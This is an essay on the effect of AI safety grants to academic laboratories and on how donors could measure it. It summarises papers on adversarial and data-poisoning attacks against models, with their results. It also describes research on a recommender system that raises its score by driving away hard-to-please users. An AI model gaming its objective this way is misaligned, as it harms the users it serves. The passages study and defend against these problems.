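Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to MIT, totaling $16.7 million, for research led by Neil Thompson on the trends and impacts of AI and computing. This was more than three times the combined total of the 2017 faculty awards. In a forum post, *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, the pseudonymous critic defun (2024) questioned whether this was a good use of the donor's money. The critic cited two of Thompson's papers and called one of them, on the cost of using AI for computer vision tasks, seemingly irrelevant to existential risk.

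Peter Slattery, who disclosed past, present and possible future ties to Thompson's group, replied that these were not "AI Safety" grants. He said they paid for modelling trends and impacts, which he thought important for safety but not only about safety. He added that much of the funded work might not have started or been published yet, and that Open Philanthropy had funded neither of the papers. Another commenter noted that neither paper acknowledged Open Philanthropy funding.

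The critic answered that it was fair to call the grants safety grants because they came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Both descriptions can be true, since the donor may have paid for economic research because it expected the results to help with AI risk. In that case, Thompson did not need to relabel anything. But anyone who adds up the donor's AI risk grants to measure its spending on safety research will include $16.7 million that, according to Slattery, was never meant only for safety research.

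The grants' stated purpose and the papers' acknowledgements are evidence against the original complaint. Both sides' judgements of the research were mostly impressions. The critic admitted they were not an expert. One commenter, who had once applied for an internship with the group, ranked its computer vision paper among the ten best on the economics of AI from recent years. The same commenter was surprised by the size of the grant because economics research is usually cheap.

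The argument was about whether the research was useful, and hardly touched on whether it would have happened anyway. Slattery said in the group's favour that it was attracting funding and interest from many sources. That may well be a sign of quality, but it also makes it more likely that someone else would have paid for some of the work. He also said some unpublished projects responded to funders' requests, and that he knew of no other research on those topics. Those projects are more likely to be work that would not have happened otherwise, since the funders chose the questions, but he could not discuss them, so readers could not check his claim.

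### A field apart from universities

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, makes a broader case for academic involvement. Transformer covers AI and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article argues that safety researchers built their own non-profits, training programmes and forums because universities were slow and poorly equipped, and that they gave up outside scrutiny and public trust by doing so.

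Much of the article's evidence comes from interviews, and not all of it favours universities. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, said academic computer science is not set up to cover the cost of training the largest models. The article gives good examples of close personal and financial ties within the field, but no comparison showing that university research on the same questions is more reliable. It also describes peer reviewers in computer science as overworked and their reviews as often poor. Its claim that the field has lost something is therefore more a reasonable judgement than a finding.

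If the article is right, a grant to an established professor could be useful even when it adds no papers, because it exposes safety research to scrutiny from people who don't already agree with it. But this only happens if the professor engages with the field's questions, which relabelling an image recognition project wouldn't require.

The article also suggests that universities no longer lack interest in safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia was not short of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Yet federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. If so, committed students whom nobody else will pay, the best case for a donor, may be more common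 now than in 2017.

In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe also wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This is an insider's joke, not a measurement, but it suggests that a donor can draw professors to a subject without restricting its grants, by making the subject popular with the students those professors want to recruit. It also suggests that some professors would have moved to the subject without any one donor's money.

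## Papers from funded laboratories before and after the grants

Professors publish much of what their laboratories do, and their papers often thank whoever paid for the work. Comparing those papers with the grant proposal is a way to check what a laboratory worked on without relying on anyone's memory or opinion. A laboratory that publishes on the same questions at about the same rate after a grant as before it has continued its earlier work. If it publishes more on those questions, it has expanded that work, and if it takes up questions it had never published on, it has moved in a new direction. The papers alone can't prove that the grant caused the change, because laboratories also grow and change direction for other reasons.

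Percy Liang's record is the most useful among the 2017 recipients because Open Philanthropy published his list of topics and several of his papers name their funders.

### What Liang had already published

The four topics that Liang gave Open Philanthropy were robustness, verification, uncertainty and the use of natural language to set a system's goals.

Two of the four topics from 2017, robustness and uncertainty, are close to topics in an earlier safety proposal. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, describes a $255,160 award to Liang from the Future of Life Institute for a project on failure detection and robustness. Liang planned to train models that would work under a family of conditions, including conditions absent from training, and to detect when a model's assumptions had failed so that the system could fall back on something safer.

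Kumar lists two papers under that award, both from 2016. In one, Fereshte Khani, Liang and a colleague built a system that answers a question only when the answer is certain, and otherwise says "don't know". It picks two models at random from all those that fit the training data perfectly and answers only if they agree. They tested it on questions about US geography, such as the population of Texas. Liang gave the institute the more serious example of someone asking how many painkillers to take, where a system that doesn't know should say so.

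The other paper, Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), gives a way to estimate how often a model will be wrong on new data when the right answers aren't available. The method works if the data come in three parts that are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. The more the three parts disagree about the answer, the more mistakes the model is probably making.

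Both papers apply older expertise to a new problem. Liang had already worked on turning English questions into formal queries, as the geography system does. For their experiments on estimating error, Steinhardt and Liang reused a mathematical routine that Liang had implemented with another student in 2013. The geography system's ability to decline to answer makes this more than relabelling, but it is still the kind of small change of topic that Myers found scientists most willing to make.

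The group described its work differently to different audiences. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017), a set of slides for a Future of Life Institute workshop, presented the same two papers and connected them to "long-term risks of AI". In the error estimation paper itself, Steinhardt and Liang said they were motivated by reliability and by another researcher's call for machine learning systems with clear contracts, like those in ordinary software. Both descriptions can be sincere, but measuring the laboratory's interest in safety from its wording would give different results for the slides and the paper.

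The natural language topic was also close to Liang's own research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Percy Liang* lists making computers easier to communicate with through natural language as one of his two research goals. Using language to set a system's goals, as well as to ask it questions, would extend that work. Verification was the only topic with no clear counterpart in the funded project.

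### A guarantee against every attack

A pair of 2018 papers on robustness is the best candidate for research that the 2017 grant made possible. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers had tested many proposed defences against known attacks, only for someone to find a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) sought a guarantee that would also cover attacks nobody had invented yet.

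They used small images of handwritten digits and let the attacker change the brightness of every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. Suppose a network sees a 7 and scores "7" above "1". An attack that aims for "1" succeeds if it wipes out that lead. The lead can only shrink so far:

lead after any attack ≥ lead before − (largest change per pixel × steepest slope within reach)

The slope adds up how strongly the lead responds to each pixel, and the steepest slope is the largest value of that sum across all the images the attacker could produce. Finding it exactly would take far too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues solved an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than the true one. Their guarantee can therefore understate how well the network resists attacks, but it never overstates it. If "7" still leads every other digit after the subtraction, no attack within the limit can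 change the network's answer.

They then trained a network to read digits while keeping this slope low. It misread 4.2 per cent of unaltered test images, and they could guarantee that no permitted attack would raise the error above 35 per cent. The strong attack they tried raised it to about 16 per cent.

The network was tiny, and the guarantee was useless for networks trained without it. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, reduced both problems. For the network in their first paper, it lowered the guaranteed maximum error rate from 35 per cent to 20 per cent. For a deeper network trained without any such guarantee, the maximum was 18 per cent, while a competing method could not rule out an error rate of 100 per cent.

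This work looks fairly new for the laboratory. The first paper cites only one earlier paper by any of its three authors.

That one earlier paper, though, was posted in June 2017, just before the grant began. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied attackers who slip false examples into a system's training data. They too complained that a defence which survives known attacks may fail against the next one, and they calculated approximate limits on the damage any attack could do. On two image tasks, with a defender who knew what clean data looked like, they put the worst possible error at 7 and 10 per cent even after an attacker had added 30 per cent more data. Film reviews were much easier to poison, with 3 per cent more data raising the error from 12 to 23 per cent.

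The laboratory therefore had the idea of certifying a defence against all attacks before the main grant started in July 2017. The first version of Raghunathan and colleagues' paper also dates from 2017, within six months of the grant's start, so they may have begun the research before the money arrived. Open Philanthropy probably did not fund the original idea, though it may have funded the laboratory's further work on it.

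### Who paid for which paper

| Paper | First posted | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* | June 2016 | None in the preprint; Hertz Foundation, NSF and Future of Life Institute in the published version |
| Steinhardt and colleagues, on poisoned data | June 2017 | Hertz Foundation, NSF, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
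| *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) | July 2017 | NSF, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, on altered images | January 2018 | None |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | November 2018 | Hertz Foundation, NSF, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |

(The Hertz Foundation and the NSF appear mostly because they gave fellowships to doctoral students.)

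These acknowledgements are poor evidence of what the 2017 grant caused. A search of the five papers for "Open Philanthropy" would find only the one on poisoned data, which the laboratory posted before the main grant began. The search would miss the November 2018 paper, which lists the funder but misspells its name as "Open Philanthrophy". The January 2018 paper, the first to extend the idea to altered images, lists no funder.

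The credit in the poisoned data paper may refer to Liang's planning grant of March 2017. Steinhardt and colleagues also thank anonymous reviewers, so they probably revised the paper after first posting it and may have added a credit for the main grant then. Either way, most of the research was finished before the main grant could have paid for it.

Shared funding also makes it hard to credit any one donor. If each funder gets full credit for every paper that lists it, Open Philanthropy gets two of the five papers and the Future of Life Institute gets three. If the funders of each paper split the credit equally, Open Philanthropy gets half a paper in total. Neither count measures how many papers would be missing without a given donor. A paper with four funders might still have been written if any one of them had not contributed. Or one funder might have paid for a student whom nobody else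 would have supported, and so deserve nearly all the credit.

Steinhardt co-wrote all three papers that thank a safety donor, and his stipend seems to have been fairly secure because he had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the NSF. The donors could still have paid for other students, computing or Liang's time. But Steinhardt, the student who appears most often in the laboratory's safety work, probably didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to continue that work. As with David Krueger in Montreal, a student's interests may explain part of what looks like the effect of a grant.

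### Robustness without a safety donor

The reading comprehension paper is the clearest evidence of what the laboratory would have done without safety grants, because no safety donor funded the paper. Robin Jia and Liang tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph of text. They added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't change the right answer. For example, when the question was how Kenya curbs corruption, they added a sentence about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the system answered "corruption".

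The trick worked on all sixteen published systems that Jia and Liang tried. The average score, which measures how much a system's answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75 to 36 out of 100. People lost only about three points on a simpler version of the test. When Jia and Liang retrained one system on examples with the inserted sentences, it recovered almost completely, but it failed again when they moved the inserted sentence and changed the type of false answer.

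Jia and Liang's paper is about robustness against adversarial attacks, the first topic on Liang's list for Open Philanthropy. The laboratory did this research with government and company money in the month the safety grant began. Jia and Liang's motive differed from a safety donor's, since they used the attacks to test whether systems really understood language. But a follow-up would probably have qualified under the broad wording of the 2017 grant.

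The paper therefore shows that displacement was possible. If Liang could move the Facebook and Microsoft money to other projects, he could have charged the next robustness project to Open Philanthropy and spent the company money on something else. Nothing in these papers suggests that he did, but finding out would require tracing what the company money paid for after July 2017.

### The donor before the donor

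The Future of Life Institute, a safety donor, had helped pay for Liang's 2016 papers on uncertainty. A simple comparison of his papers before and after 2017 counts those papers as existing work, so the later ones look like a continuation of work he would have done anyway, even though the institute had already encouraged some of it.

Open Philanthropy had also helped fund the institute's competition, so it was partly responsible for the baseline an outsider would use to judge its later grant. It funded only about a sixth of the planned awards, and nobody can say whether Liang would have won one without that money.

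The two awards probably overlapped. The Future of Life Institute planned to fund its winners for up to three years, with most projects starting by September 2015, so Liang's grant could have lasted until about September 2018. Over three years, it came to roughly $85,000 a year, nearly enough for one student. Open Philanthropy then added about four times as much per year.

As an invented example, suppose Liang's group would have written two safety papers a year with no safety funding, four with only the institute's award, and six with both the award and Open Philanthropy's grant. Comparing the years just before and just after July 2017 would suggest that the grant added two papers a year. But once the institute's money ran out, the group might have gone back to writing two a year without a new donor. If Open Philanthropy's grant kept it at six, the grant was then adding four papers a year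 rather than two.

This assumes that the group lost interest when the money stopped, as researchers with targeted grants tended to do in the American and British studies. The papers are also consistent with the institute's award having given Liang a lasting interest in safety, in which case Open Philanthropy's grant would have added less.

### A subject that was growing anyway

Other researchers were moving into Liang's topics at the same time, whether or not the same donors funded them. After a workshop on reliable machine learning in June 2016, Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions, according to Kumar. Steinhardt and colleagues wrote in 2017 of "an explosion of work" on the security of machine learning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reviews such work, including Jia and Liang's reading comprehension test.

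A laboratory that published more on robustness after 2017 may simply have been doing what much of its field was doing. That trend is a weaker explanation for the timing of Liang's first papers, since he was working on uncertainty and robustness fairly early. But it makes it much harder to claim that the grant kept him on those topics, because by 2018 a machine learning professor had good career reasons to continue working on them.

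It also affects how much the field gained from the certified defences. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, working independently, posted a method for training networks with a guaranteed limit on error under attack shortly after the first version of Raghunathan and colleagues' paper. On a network of the same design, their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 26 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for Raghunathan and colleagues' method, though the network did worse under an actual attack, with 22 per cent error compared with 15. Their method also worked on deeper networks, where it lowered the guaranteed limit to 5.7 per cent.

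If Liang's group had not written its first paper, the field would still have had a trainable guarantee within months. The group's method differed from Kolter and Wong's, and Raghunathan and colleagues thought the two complemented each other. The later version of the group's method gave useful guarantees for networks trained in other ways, which Kolter and Wong's approach did not do well. So although the group's first paper sounds more like a breakthrough, the grant may have added more through the second.

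Liang's record best fits expansion. Before the main grant, his laboratory had papers on two of the four topics and had begun to work on guarantees against all attacks. It then extended those guarantees to a new kind of attack and to larger networks. Some of this would very probably have happened without Open Philanthropy, given the students' fellowships, the earlier award and the company money. It is harder to believe that all of it would have, since $334,000 a year pays for a lot of student time and Liang had promised a fifth of his own time. Five papers are too few to estimate the size of the grant's effect.

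### Levine and Dragan

Before Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan began their joint project on robots with flawed goals, Levine had long worked on inferring goals from human behaviour, mostly to teach machines tasks. Dragan, by contrast, was already writing about safety and belonged to Russell's centre.

Dragan and Levine both promised Open Philanthropy 20 per cent of their time, but the grant probably increased Levine's time on safety more than Dragan's. If Dragan would have spent 15 per cent of her time on safety anyway and Levine 5 per cent, the grant added 5 percentage points for her and 15 for him. These figures are guesses. A donor who looked only at the quality of the safety papers might still think Dragan's half of the grant achieved more, because she needed less time to get started.

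Levine's later papers are also harder to classify than Dragan's. A paper on inferring a person's goals could be safety research, since a robot that understands what people want is less likely to do harm, or ordinary robotics, since such a robot is also easier to train. Levine was writing such papers years before any safety donor funded him, so another one after 2017 is weak evidence that the grant changed his work.

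The experiments with deliberately flawed goals are a better test. In ordinary robotics, researchers usually try to get the goal right and have little reason to study what a robot does when given the wrong one. A series of such experiments from Levine's students would suggest a new direction for him and an expansion of existing work for Dragan. Papers that only improved methods for inferring goals would look like a continuation of earlier work for both. They proposed some of each, but the terms let them change focus during the grant, so they could have dropped the experiments with flawed goals without breaking any condition.

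Based on the proposal, the work on robots and inference methods appears to continue earlier research, while Dragan's part of the safety work appears to expand existing research. The case for a new direction depends mainly on Levine's time.

### Bengio, Pineau and Precup

The same comparison is nearly impossible for Montreal, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the topics. It reported that Yoshua Bengio had presented "several potential AI safety research directions" and that its advisers liked some better than others, but it left him free to choose different ones. The only thing it said about Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup was that they were also interested in working on his agenda. Without a list, almost any later paper on reliability could count as a result of the grant.

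Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would consider the grant worthwhile even if Bengio pursued exactly the projects he had already proposed. He may have drawn up some of those projects because a donor was asking, but the statement suggests that Open Philanthropy judged the grant mainly by the quality of the research and less by whether it was new for the laboratory.

Of the Montreal papers from the grant period, Krueger and colleagues' *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) most clearly concerns AI risk. It deals with systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. For example, a system that recommends articles could, without being instructed to, improve its score by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict, because the remaining users would be easier to please.

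Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training (and otherwise *hidden*), and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard for it, so good behaviour in a complicated setting doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. They therefore built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a system will almost certainly pursue any revealed incentive.

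This is plainly safety research, not a retitled image recognition project. It is weak evidence about the grant, though, because Krueger had gone into AI with these worries and was raising them in the laboratory before 2017. Even if Open Philanthropy paid for all of the work, he would probably have written something similar on another stipend. The grant could have made more difference to students who arrived without his convictions, but there is no comparable account of what they would have studied without it.

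There is little evidence that Bengio himself expanded his research or changed its direction during the grant. Open Philanthropy found "significant overlap" between his view of AI safety and its own in 2017, but he later said he was content to continue his existing research until 2023. His case suggests that a professor can agree with a donor and accept its money for his students without changing his own work much.

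The evidence suggests that the grant did not cause Bengio's public turn to AI risk in 2023. The funding ended in about 2021, and Bengio credits Russell's book and ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. People don't always know what changed their minds, and several years around safety-minded students may have made him more receptive. But the students' influence began before the grant, and many researchers who never had a safety grant were also alarmed by ChatGPT.

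## How to tell extra research from work that would have happened anyway

Percy Liang's papers can't show how much extra safety research Open Philanthropy's funding led to. A donor could estimate this better by comparing many labs, some with grants and some without, and by collecting information that papers don't contain.

### What each explanation predicts

A laboratory can respond to a safety grant in several ways, and each should leave different traces in its papers, staff and accounts.

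| What the laboratory did | Papers | Students | Safety spending from other funds | After the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled existing work | Titles and abstracts change, but methods, datasets and references do not | New ones work on the old subjects | No change | The wording follows the next funder |
| Displaced other money | Little extra safety work, more on other subjects | New ones work on other subjects | Falls | Other funds may go back to safety |
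| Hired for safety | More safety papers, no fewer on other subjects | The group grows and a larger share works on safety | No change | Safety work shrinks as students leave |
| Changed direction | Methods and references shift too | Existing students and the professor move to safety | Steady or rising | The new topics stay |

As with the invented laboratories, counting students won't show whether the research is extra, and the accounts can miss relabeled work. Suppose a professor who was spending nothing on safety relabels an image recognition project and charges it to the safety grant. Her other safety spending can't fall because there was none, so she looks like an ideal recipient in the accounts. Someone would have to compare the project's methods and references with her earlier work to find out that nothing had changed.

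Displacement, by contrast, can't be detected from the papers, because they are real safety research. It shows up only in the financial accounts and in what the next student works on, so a donor worried about both problems needs to check these as well as the papers.

The last column is the hardest to check, and Liang's case doesn't help because Open Philanthropy renewed his grant. A donor could look only at professors whose grants ended, but it probably chose not to renew some of those grants because the professors were losing interest in safety. Including those professors would make the effect look less durable than it was.

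### Classifying papers without knowing who was funded

The cheapest test uses published papers. Raters, or a language model, sort papers by topic without knowing which professors had grants, and the donor then compares recipients with similar professors who had none. The raters shouldn't see names, acknowledgements or dates, because all of these could influence their judgement. (A language model may still recognise a famous paper.)

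The comparison group is essential because the whole field has been moving towards safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They mainly studied how rarely safety research deals with racial harm, but their counts also give a baseline for funded laboratories. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. A laboratory that won a grant in 2023 and quadrupled its share of safety papers by 2025 would only have kept up with these conferences.

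Difference-in-differences allows for such a trend. Suppose that safety papers made up 15 per cent of recipients' output before their grants and 25 per cent afterwards, while the share among similar professors without grants rose from 12 to 20 per cent:

effect = (25 − 15) − (20 − 12) = 2 percentage points

A donor who looked only at the recipients would claim 10 points.

Even the 2-point effect is uncertain, because it depends on the trend adding the same number of points to every laboratory's share. Both groups' shares grew by exactly two thirds, so if the trend instead multiplies every share by the same factor, the grants had no effect. The donor can largely avoid this problem by choosing comparison professors who also started at 15 per cent.

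The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro counted research on highly capable systems as safety, and put work on robustness and uncertainty in narrower models into a separate class. Much of what Liang's group published between 2016 and 2018 would probably fall into that separate class, so by their definition his first grant might appear to have bought very little safety research. A donor should write down its definition before anyone classifies a paper, and ideally repeat the classification with a narrower one.

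Language models seem good enough to do the sorting, though they are less consistent at judging whether safety is a real goal of a paper. When Silva and Oduro ran a second model on a sample, it agreed with the first 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. The two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was a real goal or a side note, which is only moderately better than chance because most papers passed. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29, which is reassuring. But a donor most needs to get this judgement right, because safety is only a side note in a relabelled paper.

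They also gave the models only titles and abstracts, the text a professor changes when she relabels existing work as safety research. A donor could detect relabelling by classifying each paper twice, once from its abstract and once from its methods and references. If recipients' abstracts shift towards safety much faster than their methods do, the recipients are probably relabelling. Similarity scores like those Myers used for NIH calls could measure both shifts.

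The main flaw of this design is that donors don't choose professors at random. Open Philanthropy talked to Liang for months before funding him and may have noticed an interest that did not yet show in his papers. A comparison professor with the same publication record could lack that interest, and researchers would then attribute to the grant a change that would have happened without it.

Tham and colleagues had a similar worry about laboratories whose NIH money arrived late. They confirmed that staff in these laboratories and in laboratories funded on time had followed similar paths before the delays, and that the two groups of laboratories had similar staffing and research output. They also checked laboratories with several grants, which a late grant should hardly have affected, and found that it hadn't affected them.

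A study of safety grants could include a similar check. Papers that a laboratory posts within a few weeks of an award must be based on earlier work, as Liang's paper on poisoned data was. If recipients publish more safety papers than the comparison group in those weeks, the donor picked people who were moving into safety research anyway.

Professors without safety money are also becoming hard to find. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients of one $14.5 million round, including professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Princeton and Columbia. If the comparison group has safety grants from other donors, any one donor's grants will seem to have achieved less than they did.

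### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A donor that ranks its applicants can compare those who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as economists did with the NIH. This deals better with hidden interest in safety, because everyone in the study wanted a safety grant enough to apply for one. The donor has to keep every applicant's name and score, the funding cutoff, and a record of any exceptions it made.

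The Alignment Project, an alignment research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, may have such records. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications for its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The other 41 shortlisted teams came fairly close, though some may have been well below the funding cutoff.

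These 41 are not quite an untreated group, because the institute's staff helped every shortlisted team sharpen its plans, its budget and its account of how the research would make AI safer. If writing a proposal can draw researchers towards a subject, as Mancuso and Broström suggest, this help could have drawn the losers towards AI safety too. Comparing winners with losers would therefore measure the effect of the money but not that of the competition. To estimate the competition's effect, the institute would also have to follow some of the 700 or so teams it turned down before the shortlist.

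Rejected applicants are hard to follow. Myers notes that when scientists fail in a targeted NIH call and resubmit the same idea as an ordinary application, nothing in the agency's data links the two. Rejected applicants may also win money from another safety donor. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) lists funding from another source among the events that a study has to plan for in advance. Before it sees the results, a donor should decide how to treat these applicants. It could count their safety papers in full, which tests whether its own grant was needed, or analyse them separately, which is more useful for learning what safety money does in general.

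The main flaw of a near-miss comparison is that it can't estimate a grant's effect on the donor's favourite candidate, or on professors the donor approached itself, as it did in 2017.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

A lottery would remove most of the remaining doubt. Reviewers would first reject the proposals they consider too weak to fund, and the donor would then pick at random from the rest. Apart from chance differences, winners and losers should be alike, even in ways nobody has measured.

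The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants at random since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of its applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published papers at 0.95 times the losers' rate, but the margin of error ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have cut output by a third or raised it by more than a third. That range easily includes both the 7 per cent gain that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants and no gain at all. Random selection removed the bias, but 88 people were too few to give a useful answer, and the study measured publications and citations, not topics.

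The Austrian Science Fund uses a lottery for small, risky projects of up to €175,000, and it paid for an outside evaluation. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes how the consultancy Technopolis compared funded with unfunded applicants using surveys, interviews and publication data. The lottery changed which projects the fund supported, because past citations counted for less. Citation counts also varied more among winners' papers than among papers from the fund's ordinary grants. Vingre works for Technopolis, so this is the evaluators' own account, but it shows that a funder can let outsiders study the applicants it rejected.

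A safety donor that wants to fund the best professors could still fund its clear favourites directly and draw lots only among proposals that its reviewers can't rank against each other. The main limit of this design is that the result would apply only to that middle group.

A lottery may also change who applies. Before the British Academy introduced a lottery for its small research grants, it received about 600 applications per round. In a recent round, it received more than 1,100. About 60 per cent pass the quality check, so over 600 enter the draw. No safety programme for professors gets nearly that many good proposals.

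### Asking what the laboratory will stop doing

These comparisons don't cover laboratory budgets, where displacement happens. A donor could ask each applicant for a list of current and pending support, with the amount, end date and purpose of each award. US federal agencies routinely ask for something similar. The list should include gifts. The applicant would then update it every year and mark which students and projects each source paid for.

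In the hypothetical laboratory that chose to spend 15 per cent of its budget on safety, the donor could see the displacement in two lines of an annual budget, because the professor's own safety spending falls from $300,000 to $15,760. That spending also varies from year to year for other reasons, so the donor would need several years of figures, preferably including some from rejected applicants.

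A donor should also ask what the laboratory will stop doing if it gets the grant. If a professor who promises a fifth of her time says she won't stop doing anything, she may already be spending that time on safety. If she names a computer vision project she will wind down, the donor can check two years later whether she did. The donor can also ask which students she plans to hire if she gets the grant and which if she doesn't.

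The main flaw of this approach is that the professor may not answer honestly, because she wants the money and can guess which answer the donor prefers. Plans also change for good reasons. University payroll records, such as those that Tham and colleagues linked to tax data, offer a partial check because they show which grant paid each person. But they may not cover company gifts, and a laboratory could hide a good deal of displacement there.

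Asking is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort. Open Philanthropy did some of this in 2016, when it listed Stuart Russell's other grants and how much of that money he had already committed. Funders could reasonably ask the same of any professor who receives a million dollars.

### How many laboratories a test needs

Safety donors may simply have funded too few laboratories to measure their effect. The number needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much laboratories vary for other reasons. Suppose that a donor wants to detect a 10-point rise in the share of safety papers, and that changes in this share vary across laboratories with a standard deviation of 20 points. The usual formula is

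laboratories in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63

The study needs 63 grant recipients and 63 comparison laboratories to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of half a standard deviation, with the risk of a false alarm held at 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition funded 37 projects, too few for a study of this size.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of laboratories needed. Detecting the 2-point effect in the earlier example would take about 1,570 laboratories in each group, probably more than all the safety donors together will ever fund.

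The next table gives the smallest rise that a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting at each group size, calculated by rearranging the formula.

| Recipients | Comparison laboratories | Smallest detectable rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 24 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 37 | 37 | 13 |
| 37 | 200 | 10 |
| 60 | 41 | 11 |

Adding comparison laboratories takes little work, because the donor only has to classify their papers. With 200 of them, 37 recipients would be just enough. But at least 16 of the 37 projects in 2015 were policy work or went to people and organisations already committed to the cause. With the remaining 21 at most, the donor could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 12 points, however many comparison laboratories it added.

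The last row uses the numbers from the Alignment Project's shortlist. If the institute had considered all 101 teams fundable and chosen 60 by lottery, it could have detected a rise of about 11 points. A near-miss comparison of the same teams would be less sensitive, because it relies mostly on the teams closest to the cutoff.

The assumed standard deviation of 20 points is plausible. If a laboratory publishes ten papers a year and each has a one in five chance of being about safety, chance alone will make its safety share change from one year to the next with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Comparing the four years before the grant with the four years after reduces that to about 9 points. The true figure would be higher, because laboratories also differ in real ways and one student may write several papers on the same topic. If the standard deviation for the four-year comparison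 were 12 points, about 23 laboratories in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point rise, so a donor who can wait four years for results needs far fewer grants.

Stafford and colleagues were more pessimistic about trials of research funding. In their example, a British health funder would need 264 funded projects, which would take more than seven years to select and about seventeen to yield final results. But that trial would test whether a lottery picks better projects than a committee does, so it would compare two groups of funded projects and measure benefit to patients. A safety donor could use the applicants it rejects as the comparison group and count papers within a few years.

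They also suggest that funders pool their recipients to get a large enough sample. Safety donors could do the same, but each defines safety differently, so someone would have to reclassify all the papers by a common standard.

### Recent programmes as possible tests

Four recent programmes have funded safety research by academics, but none of the funders seems to have published a comparison of its recipients with rejected applicants. Making that comparison now would be much more feasible for some programmes than for others.

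A joint programme of the NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, probably has the best records. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the programme's call for proposals, offered $20 million over two years in awards of up to $1.5 million. Outside reviewers assess every proposal. Recipients report to the agency each year and write a public summary of the results when the grant ends. They must also thank all three funders in their papers, and the suggested wording includes the grant number, which would avoid most of the confusion over who paid for Liang's papers. Open Philanthropy can see the proposals, anonymous reviews and project reports, so it may already have much of the data for a near-miss comparison.

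The call also made it harder to relabel other work as safety research. It excluded projects that improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which was the first topic on Liang's 2017 list. But the NSF did not allow applicants to promise contributions of their own, so it could not have asked professors to match the grant with other money.

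The programme is small, however, with $10.9 million going to 11 projects (Cooper, 2024). Most of the researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Control engineers have long tried to prove that a machine will stay within safe limits, so a careless classification would count much of their earlier work as AI safety. The workshop report sets out a research agenda and does not evaluate the grants. Some projects can run until about 2028, so nobody can check for a lasting change of direction before roughly 2030.

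The Alignment Project has more recipients, but they are very mixed. The UK government announced the awards in February 2026, so there are few results to measure yet. One award went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI. Presumably nearly all of its work was already about safety, so that share can hardly rise. Another went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. If they had published little on AI safety before, the grant could replace little safety work they were already doing, and new papers on the subject would be fairly good evidence of a change. A useful study would analyse such newcomers separately.

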